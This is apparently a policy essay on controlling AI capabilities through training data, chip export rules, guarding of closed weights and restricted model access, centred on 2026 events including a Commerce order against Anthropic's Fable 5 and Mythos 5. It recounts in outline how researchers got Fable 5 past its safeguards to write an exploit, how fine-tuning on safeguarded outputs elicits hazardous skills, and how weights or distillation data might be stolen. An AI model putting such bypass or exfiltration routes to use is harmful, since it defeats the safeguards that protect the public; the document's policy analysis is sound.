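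A stronger model can supply much of the training data that experts would otherwise write, even on subjects its safeguards are supposed to block. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's answers closed about 40 percent of its gap with an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field. Filtering textbook knowledge out of public weights is therefore less effective if a hosted model has that knowledge.

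The main scientific doubt about the five levels is that a stronger model might predict the results of experiments that nobody has published. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to acquire the most worrying abilities. They point out that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce, and say that they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from unrestricted data.

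### Where data is scarce enough to control

Data can be a chokepoint when a capability depends on a narrow set of measurements that few laboratories can make and none has released. Cheaper chips and better algorithms don't remove the need to grow cells, infect animals or run physical tests, so the cost of rebuilding such a dataset should fall more slowly than the cost of training on it. Measurements of dangerous viral traits are the clearest example. Weapons test results that governments already keep secret probably qualify too. Controlling such data can delay others until they repeat the work, but, as with closed weights, only if the data don't leak.

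Established science is an intermediate case. Filtering can keep a specialised field out of a public model, and an amateur may not know which papers to collect to restore it. A competent group can collect those papers or get much of their content from a stronger model. Filtering therefore offers some protection against people with little skill or patience, but almost none against a foreign state.

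Data that teaches programming, mathematics and general reasoning is too plentiful and widespread to control. A thousand examples were enough to bring out the reasoning ability of the public model behind s1, and removing everything that contributes to reasoning would leave a model that nobody wanted. The same is mostly true of hacking. A model that can read, write and debug large programs has most of what it needs to find flaws in them, and no developer will filter programming out of a model it hopes people will use. Roland and colleagues isolated cybersecurity in one of their modules, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into computer systems.

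## Controlling chips and computing power

Data for teaching AI models programming and reasoning is plentiful, but the chips that process it are scarce. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them, hold them in a warehouse and trace them to a buyer, which they cannot do with a file. In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s, Nvidia processors for training and running AI, were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

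Few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the H200 for Nvidia, and the foreign direct product rule lets the US government control what such factories sell.

Every task also takes chip time. A company that gives a thousand chips to its customers for a week cannot train models on them that week. A chip control therefore limits how much a rival can do at once, and its effect depends on what the rival wants to do.

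### Four uses of computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for months. The chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and normally sit in one data centre or a few closely linked ones. This makes large training runs the easiest use of chips to notice and limit.

Experiments take even more computing in total. In the April essay that estimated the savings from distillation, Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, such as testing whether a promising method still works in a larger model. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, although they can learn from what the leaders have already done. Reinforcement learning also takes a lot of computing because the model attempts each task many times. Much of this work consists of separate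 jobs that a developer can spread over several data centres.

The computing power needed to serve customers grows in proportion to how many there are and how much they use. Agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use far more than people asking occasional questions. A developer that runs short of chips, as Moonshot did after unveiling Kimi K3, has to choose between serving customers and doing research.

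Small-scale adaptation, such as the fine-tuning behind s1, needs so little that many universities and small companies can afford it.

### One copy of Kimi K3, and ten thousand

Kimi K3 is among the largest models that anyone can download, with 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2,800 gigabytes. An H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, which gives 1,128 gigabytes per server. Holding the weights therefore takes at least three servers, which have 3,384 gigabytes in total and leave 584 free.

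A running model uses the spare memory to store temporary data on each conversation. If an agent with a long task needs 10 gigabytes, one copy of K3 can serve 50 agents at once, so 10,000 agents need 200 copies. The table also assumes a rent of $3 per chip-hour and 10 kilowatts of power per server, excluding cooling.

| Copies of K3 | Agents at once | H200 chips | Power | Rent per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
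| 1 | 50 | 24 | 30 kilowatts | $630,000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 4,800 | 6 megawatts | $126 million |
| 10,000 | 500,000 | 240,000 | 300 megawatts | $6.3 billion |

These figures cover memory only. Agents sharing a copy slow one another down, so an operator who wanted quick answers would need more chips.

A single copy can also run on less hardware. If each weight is quantised to half a byte, the model takes up 1,400 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes of memory each. At the late-November price of $7.19 per chip-hour given in The Business Times, renting that server would cost about $58 an hour.

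Chip controls cannot stop a small group from running or adapting one public model. The group could lawfully rent the necessary eight-chip server in most of the world, and eight chips are easy to smuggle. But a government can realistically hope to keep a rival from assembling 240,000 chips. Chip controls are therefore nearly useless for denying a capability that is dangerous in a single copy, such as help with a pathogen, and much more useful against one that is dangerous mainly when many copies run at once.

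### American rules in December 2026

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China but has made an exception for the H200, which is a generation behind. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, and officials now consider each application individually.

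Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* gives the technical limits. A chip must move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second to and from its memory and have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is roughly the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is well over the limit.

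The exporter must also meet conditions set out in the Federal Register. China and Macau together may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers do. The sales must not take factory capacity away from chips for American users, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff.

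Washington approved sales of H200s to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but in July the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Beijing let in the first deliveries in August. American licences were thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

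On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the quarter to 25 October. According to AsiaOne, she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. For much of 2026, then, the Chinese government kept out H200s that the US government was willing to let Chinese companies buy.

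Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that its licence requirement covers their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*. But BIS had long left cloud computing outside its regulations, so Chinese companies could rent chips from a data centre in, say, Malaysia instead of owning them.

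A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this kind of renting. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule to keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. Under the main provision, Morrison Foerster explains, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Several data centres count as one if their operator has networked them to share work as a unified whole. The requirement also applies if someone buys chips for another purpose and later puts them to this use.

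The rule works through the supply of chips, so a data centre that ignores it risks losing its next shipment. Centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule does not make renting itself an export. A bill to bring remote access directly under export law has passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists two exemptions. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries if monthly reports go to the government, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The second exemption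 could be hard to enforce because the chips used in these systems can also train language models. BIS has also tightened the checks that chip factories must make on orders from certain foreign designers, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to have an AI chip made abroad by describing it as something else.

### Which uses the rules reach

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H200s, or the same number of H100s, which are equally fast but have less memory. That is enough to run 31 copies of Kimi K3, which could support about 1,500 agents under the assumptions above. It is also enough to repeat the training of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 in six months, at the chip speed in the European Commission's example. A Chinese developer could stay below the limit and still train a respectable model if it already knew exactly how, but it would have little computing power left for the experiments needed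 to work that out.

The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, so a developer might rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. This would work well for small experiments and for serving customers, but badly for a large training run, because connecting the sites closely enough to train one model would probably make them count as a single linked group. The table gives the likely effect of all the chip rules on each use. Its figure for frontier training comes from Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5.

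| Use | Typical need | Effect of the chip rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier training | 17,000 H100s for three months | Strong, because the chips must work together |
| Experiments and reinforcement learning | More than the final training run | Considerable in total, weak on any single job |
| Serving many users or agents | 4,800 H200s for 10,000 agents | Limits the number served, not the quality of the answers |
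| Small-scale adaptation | 16 H100s for half an hour | Practically none |

Some Chinese internet companies now have 10,000 H200s, enough to repeat the training of K2.5 in about two weeks or complete a run the size of GPT-5's in about five months. Such a company can therefore do a very large run occasionally, but it is at a disadvantage against an American rival that can do one while serving its customers and testing hundreds of new ideas.

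### The tenfold gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI takes this as a rough measure of the gap between the leading American developers and their poorer competitors. The comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are much bigger companies. American export controls also cause only part of the difference in spending, because MiniMax and Zhipu are young firms with far less money than Anthropic and would have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

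Ho guesses that the gap in total computing power between American and Chinese companies has not changed much, and that this is why Chinese models have stayed at a fairly steady distance from the frontier. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls and weak domestic production hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Zhipu, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

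The gap could also start to widen itself, because a company with more chips can run more copies of its best model to help with its research, and so find better methods sooner. Ho judged in April that this help was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, limiting the number of agents a rival can run would also slow its work on the next model.

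### Signs of delay

The best evidence that chip limits slow Chinese developers comes from people who know the developers' plans. On 26 November, Reuters reported (via The Business Times) that Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. One source said the new rule could also push Zhipu's already late GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, into 2027.

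The rule was only a week old, so it hardly explains GLM-5.5's original delay. Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete cut-off, but under the rule companies can still rent computing power below the limit or from a licensed centre. The sources were anonymous, and Chinese developers have an interest in describing the rule as damaging before BIS's comment period ends on 19 January. But Moonshot would have no reason to expect such a delay if it could easily get as much computing power in China.

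Commercial behaviour supports the same conclusion. Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia processors in an Indonesian data centre, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). At late-November prices, that sum would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, far more than the new limit allows. B300 rental prices fell by 7 percent between the end of October and 24 November, and data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. A fall in Chinese demand would explain both, though one month's price change could have other causes.

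Lengthening the interval between releases increases the average lag by a smaller amount. If each new Moonshot model starts out five months behind the best closed model and falls further behind until the next one appears, Moonshot's average lag is eight months with a release every six months and eleven months with a release every twelve. The increase for open models as a group would be smaller if other developers released good models in between, but most of the likely candidates are Chinese and face the same rule. DeepSeek's researchers reportedly think that losing distillation alone could have a similar effect, increasing their lag from between three and six months to about nine.

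### Efficiency, smuggling and Chinese chips

Critics say that Chinese developers learn to use less computing power when it is scarce. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with a very rough estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1. Developers with little computing power also have more reason to try unusual methods that might save a great deal of it, whereas a company with a huge training run has more to lose if such a method fails.

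Ho replies that an efficient method closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and the American companies read them. Some inventions, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more computing for developers that use more of it, so they favour the richest developers. Developers also need chips to run the experiments that lead to new methods.

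Copying the leaders' methods is cheaper than developing them. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would keep improving in that time. Ho concludes that efficient methods and distillation together probably cannot make up for a tenfold gap in computing power, but does not rule out a breakthrough that would. The critics' argument is stronger against a control meant to deny one fixed capability, since every gain in efficiency lowers the number of chips that capability requires.

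Smuggling and disguised renting weaken the controls more directly. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. According to the official account in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore has investigated whether exporters made false declarations about servers that went through its port to Malaysia.

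Smuggling large numbers of servers leaves purchase records, customs forms and electricity bills, so investigators have far more evidence than when someone copies a file. Even so, in November 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Some senators want Commerce to track chips after their sale. The new rule requires data centres to identify their end users, but suppliers need a licence only if they know who those users are, so a Chinese customer may try to rent through an intermediary.

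China can also make its own chips. By August, according to the headline of James's article, home-made chips had cornered the Chinese market. Their share grew more easily because both governments have largely closed that market to Nvidia, and a large share of sales does not mean that buyers have enough computing power. Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad at the same time. Ho expects China's odds of catching up in chip production to rise over time, so a control that works in 2026 may do little in the 2030s. Some senators want to slow China's progress by making the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on what Chinese chipmakers can buy.

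The last objection is that controls give China a reason to replace American suppliers. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, said in April that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but the argument has some merit, because a Chinese chipmaker with guaranteed customers can use their money to improve its products.

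China's conduct in 2026 suggests that selling it more chips would not remove its incentive to find alternatives. The United States offered H200s, but China restricted their import because it wanted to depend less on American technology. Four years of American controls probably contributed to that decision, and a change in American policy may not be enough to reverse it. Other countries have had less time to decide whether to reduce their own dependence. A Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can get without one, so it has a new reason to consider Chinese suppliers.

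## Guarding closed weights and access to hosted models

A rival gets the most out of scarce chips by running the best available model, and the best models are closed. Their developers hold the only lawful copies of the weights and decide who may use the models, so each developer is a chokepoint. A foreign state can get around this control by stealing the weights, or its companies can become customers. The American government tried to block the second route in June 2026 with an export order against Anthropic.

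### RAND's five levels

Most discussion of weight theft uses a scale that Nevo and colleagues published in 2024 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The scale has five security levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) defines by the attacks each can probably stop:

| Level | Attacks that the defences can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateur attempts |
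| 2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The institutions in the last two rows are mainly the intelligence services of large states. Levels 4 and 5 differ mostly in how hard those services try. A developer may therefore need better security because its models have become valuable enough to be a top priority for them, even if they have learned nothing new.

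Some defences are fairly simple, such as Anthropic's requirement that two people approve access to weights and its limits on how fast data can leave its systems. At 20 megabits a second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take nine days instead of a few hours, or a little over two days if the thief first quantised them to a quarter of their size. Such limits are practical because customers receive mostly text, and ten thousand agents each producing 50 tokens a second need only about 16 megabits a second. A thief might still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a scheme to make this covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours.

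Level 5 is much harder to reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tries to specify it, drawing on American government standards for secure rooms, shielded enclosures and stray signals from electronic equipment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects that securing buildings and hardware supply chains would take years. RAND called robust protection against states "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of changes to Anthropic's safety policy.

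### How well developers guard their weights

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is only mildly reassuring, because a competent intelligence service would keep a theft secret and the victim might never notice it.

Anthropic admits that it could not reliably stop such a service. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, explains that Anthropic designed its protections against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

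In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments by RAND put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully" at that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had no access to its internal systems, and notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The disagreement matters little for a control aimed at China, because Anthropic's own account also puts it below level 4.

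Developers have recommended security levels for the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework, apparently Google DeepMind's, that calls for level 2 once a model gives significant help with weapons of mass destruction and level 4 once it can automate AI research. The framework says the whole field must adopt level 4. Anthropic's policy also recommends level 4 for the industry, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi.

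Rosen says better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening supply chains and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of new models. A company that did this alone might fall behind, and a thief could take a similar model from a less careful competitor. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require developers to do more. A requirement on all of them would at least keep a company from falling behind because it improved its security first.

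### What a thief gains

A thief has a working copy of the model as soon as the transfer finishes and can run it on a few dozen chips, and no company can cut off access. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards, as it can with public weights. The thief can also read the model's full reasoning and exact probabilities, which makes the stolen model a better teacher for distillation than a hosted one.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets no updates and none of the staff who know how to build the next model. The thief would have to steal the training code and data separately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". That estimate seems too high for a released model. By most estimates for 2026, open-weight models were four to eight months behind closed ones, so everyone else could download something about as good within that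 time. Stealing a model several months before its release might give the thief roughly a year's advantage. For the advantage to last years, the developer's private lead would have to be much longer, or the thief would have to use the model to speed up its own research.

An export licence requirement would do little to stop spies from stealing model weights, because they would not apply for a licence. Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government is already a federal crime, and an additional charge is unlikely to deter an intelligence officer in another country. Licensing can reduce the number of places from which someone could steal the weights, as the 2025 rule would have done by setting security conditions for copies held abroad, but it does not protect the developer's own servers in the United States.

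Restricting access can make theft more likely. Anthropic's August report observes that stricter customer checks and better defences against distillation make the lawful and semi-lawful routes to a model more expensive, so stealing the weights becomes comparatively attractive. A government that closes those routes without improving security may therefore push a determined rival towards theft, the only one of these routes that provides the full model.

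### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both are the same underlying model. The company sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

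At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States, including at Anthropic's own offices. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

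On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

A second letter, on 26 June, partly reopened access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the order.

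On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 went back to approved American organisations. Anthropic was still negotiating access for foreign partners. By then the company had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

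Lutnick's first letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The EAR let BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. But both powers concern the transfer of controlled items, and it is not obvious that someone who types a question into a chatbot receives one.

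Rozenshtein separates three things the government might be controlling. The weights fit the legal definition of technology best, but customers never receive them. A model's answers might count as technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Access to the running model is the hardest to fit into the definition because of BIS's long-standing position on remote use.

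Mayer Brown cites BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that set out this position and were all still on the agency's website when the order took effect. The House also passed its bill on remote access because members thought BIS needed new authority. The order's breadth is another problem, because it covered every foreigner worldwide, while the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that BIS normally uses such letters to restrict dealings with specific parties. The four House members asked whether Commerce had also skipped the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

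The government also has a serious argument. Loveless notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If a safeguard fails, a model can give a foreign user a working exploit, which is hard to distinguish from emailing one. Officials could then argue that blocking all foreign access was the only safe course until Anthropic fixed the safeguard.

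This argument supports a ban on certain answers, or on users linked to certain governments, much better than it supports a ban on a Canadian using the model to draft a contract. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order while the case was pending. BIS's November rule on rented chips did not rely on the theory behind the June letter.

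### The stated reason and the suspicions

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein quotes, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to RANE's *U.S. Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon's findings had reportedly made the White House worry about Chinese access. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and he said a letter of this kind did not need review by other departments.

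Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. If these tests are right, the order denied foreigners a capability they could easily get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company, so that capability falls below the lower bound of controllability.

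The tests come from the company the order hurt, and they do not fully answer the government's concern. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Officials could reasonably fear that someone who had found one gap in the safeguards would find a wider one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that people would probably find ways to bypass safeguards broadly in the future. But it argued that one narrow method did not justify withdrawing a product, since every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

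Some critics suspected a political motive for the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. But two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that officials were simply punishing Anthropic. The government still treated the companies differently, since it sent OpenAI a request before GPT-5.6 launched but sent Anthropic an order, with threatened penalties, three days after Anthropic's launch.

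### Government access before release

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order meant to address such risks through a voluntary framework. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to design the framework, according to Compliance Week. Developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get it early.

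OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June under a similar arrangement, before the framework existed. It had shown officials what the model could do and, at their request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. According to Axios, it also said such reviews were not sustainable.

Early access lets the government test a model and its safeguards before anyone can misuse it, and spares customers an abrupt withdrawal later. After June, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing and prompt reports of serious failures. It also wants a common standard for judging how serious a safeguard bypass is, based on what an attacker gains, how many tasks the bypass works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's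 technique would have scored low on what an attacker gains.

The framework is less voluntary than its name suggests. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* describes the result as de facto licensing, in which officials decide whether a model goes to the public, to approved users or to nobody.

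### Four ways to offer a model

A developer, or a government that can influence one, has four main choices about who uses a model. The table gives the probable effects of each.

| Who may use the model | Distillation | Allies' trust | Incentive to use open weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone who pays | Easiest | High, unless access seems revocable | Mainly price, privacy and control |
| Verified customers | Harder on a large scale | Depends on whether allies get equal terms | Somewhat higher |
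| Trusted partners | Very difficult | Low among those left out | High among those left out |
| The developer's own staff | No direct route for outsiders | Low if allies want the capability | High once open models match the best on sale |

A developer that sells access openly has to make its model's answers less useful to copy. Besides summarising Fable 5's reasoning, Anthropic has a smaller model paraphrase the passages of 50 to 500 tokens that Fable writes between tool calls. Models that Anthropic fine-tuned on the altered transcripts learned clearly less about programming and hacking, though the results in biology were mixed. As of mid-July, only Fable had this protection, and Anthropic called it "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass it.

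Customer checks make it harder to open thousands of false accounts. The Chinese campaigns that Anthropic reported in February used 24,000 accounts, averaging about 670 exchanges each. But the company thinks about 10,000 transcripts can be enough for useful distillation. Twenty front companies with genuine papers could collect that many with 500 requests each, which would look like ordinary business. Identity checks therefore work best together with monitoring over time. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to spot patterns that no single request would reveal, which is a drawback for customers who don't want it to keep anything.

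Checking users' identity is also different from checking their nationality, which Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says developers and their customers must now consider. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality in June, Americans could have kept using Fable. But allies may worry more about a system that can exclude only foreigners. The June order also cut off American businesses, which gave the government a strong domestic reason to lift it. An order that affected only foreigners could have lasted much longer.

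Restricting a model to trusted partners leaves few accounts to watch and makes large-scale distillation very difficult, but people outside that group can still gain access, for example through the developer's suppliers. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several models, and they could reach the restricted Mythos Preview for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, closed the route the same day, and found that nobody had taken any weights.

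Releasing a model only to selected partners also gives those left out a strong reason to look at open-weight models. The first partner list for Mythos 5 consisted of American organisations, so a European power company had to manage without a tool that its American counterpart could use. To appeal to excluded customers, an open-weight model only has to be better than what they can buy.

Anthropic already keeps one of its best models for internal use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026) reports that staff use it heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, says the model scored 62.8 percent on a test of its ability to replace the company's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Thezvi suggests that Anthropic may have specialised the model for internal tasks or may consider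 it too dangerous to release.

Rivals may still gain some of an internal model's abilities by distilling public models that the developer trains on data from the internal model. Internal use lets the developer keep the weights in fewer data centres, which gives thieves fewer places to attack, but it also makes the weights worth more to steal because there is no lawful way to get anything similar. Allies would have no access to the model and would depend on whatever the developer or the American government chose to share.

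### Allies look for alternatives

The June order damaged trust mainly because it was sudden and treated friends and rivals alike. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. In *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Chris McGuire complained that Canadians had lost access to the models while loopholes still let the chips used to make them reach China.

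The day after the shutdown, a competitor, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 and promised customers access without borders. Another, the Japanese company Sakana, offered a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The order can have influenced only the marketing of these models, since nobody trains such a model overnight, though Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, treat the releases themselves as responses to it. They also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of the use of its leading models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before June, and low prices probably explain much of it.

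The longer-term effect may resemble that of American control over GPS. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and it kept the power to deny the service after ending that practice in 2000. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite having been allied with Washington for decades. Woodward and Rogoyski think allies have even more reason to doubt American assurances about AI, because the services belong to private companies with obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

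Most allies cannot soon build an AI equivalent of Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models. For a small country, the realistic substitute is therefore an open-weight model, usually a Chinese one. Because this replaces one dependence with another, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies also negotiate guarantees of access. To be useful, a guarantee would have to limit the kind of discretion Lutnick kept for himself in the 26 June letter.

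## What a delay of a few months is worth

By most estimates, allies who negotiate early access to a frontier model get it four to eight months before anyone can download something similar. The value of that delay depends on what people can get done in those months, though critics of weight controls usually assume that such a short delay is worth little.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. During this time, people can prepare for what they know criminals or terrorists will soon be able to do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has a dangerous capability gets harder as more developers can build it, so societies should also reduce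 the harm it does once it has spread.

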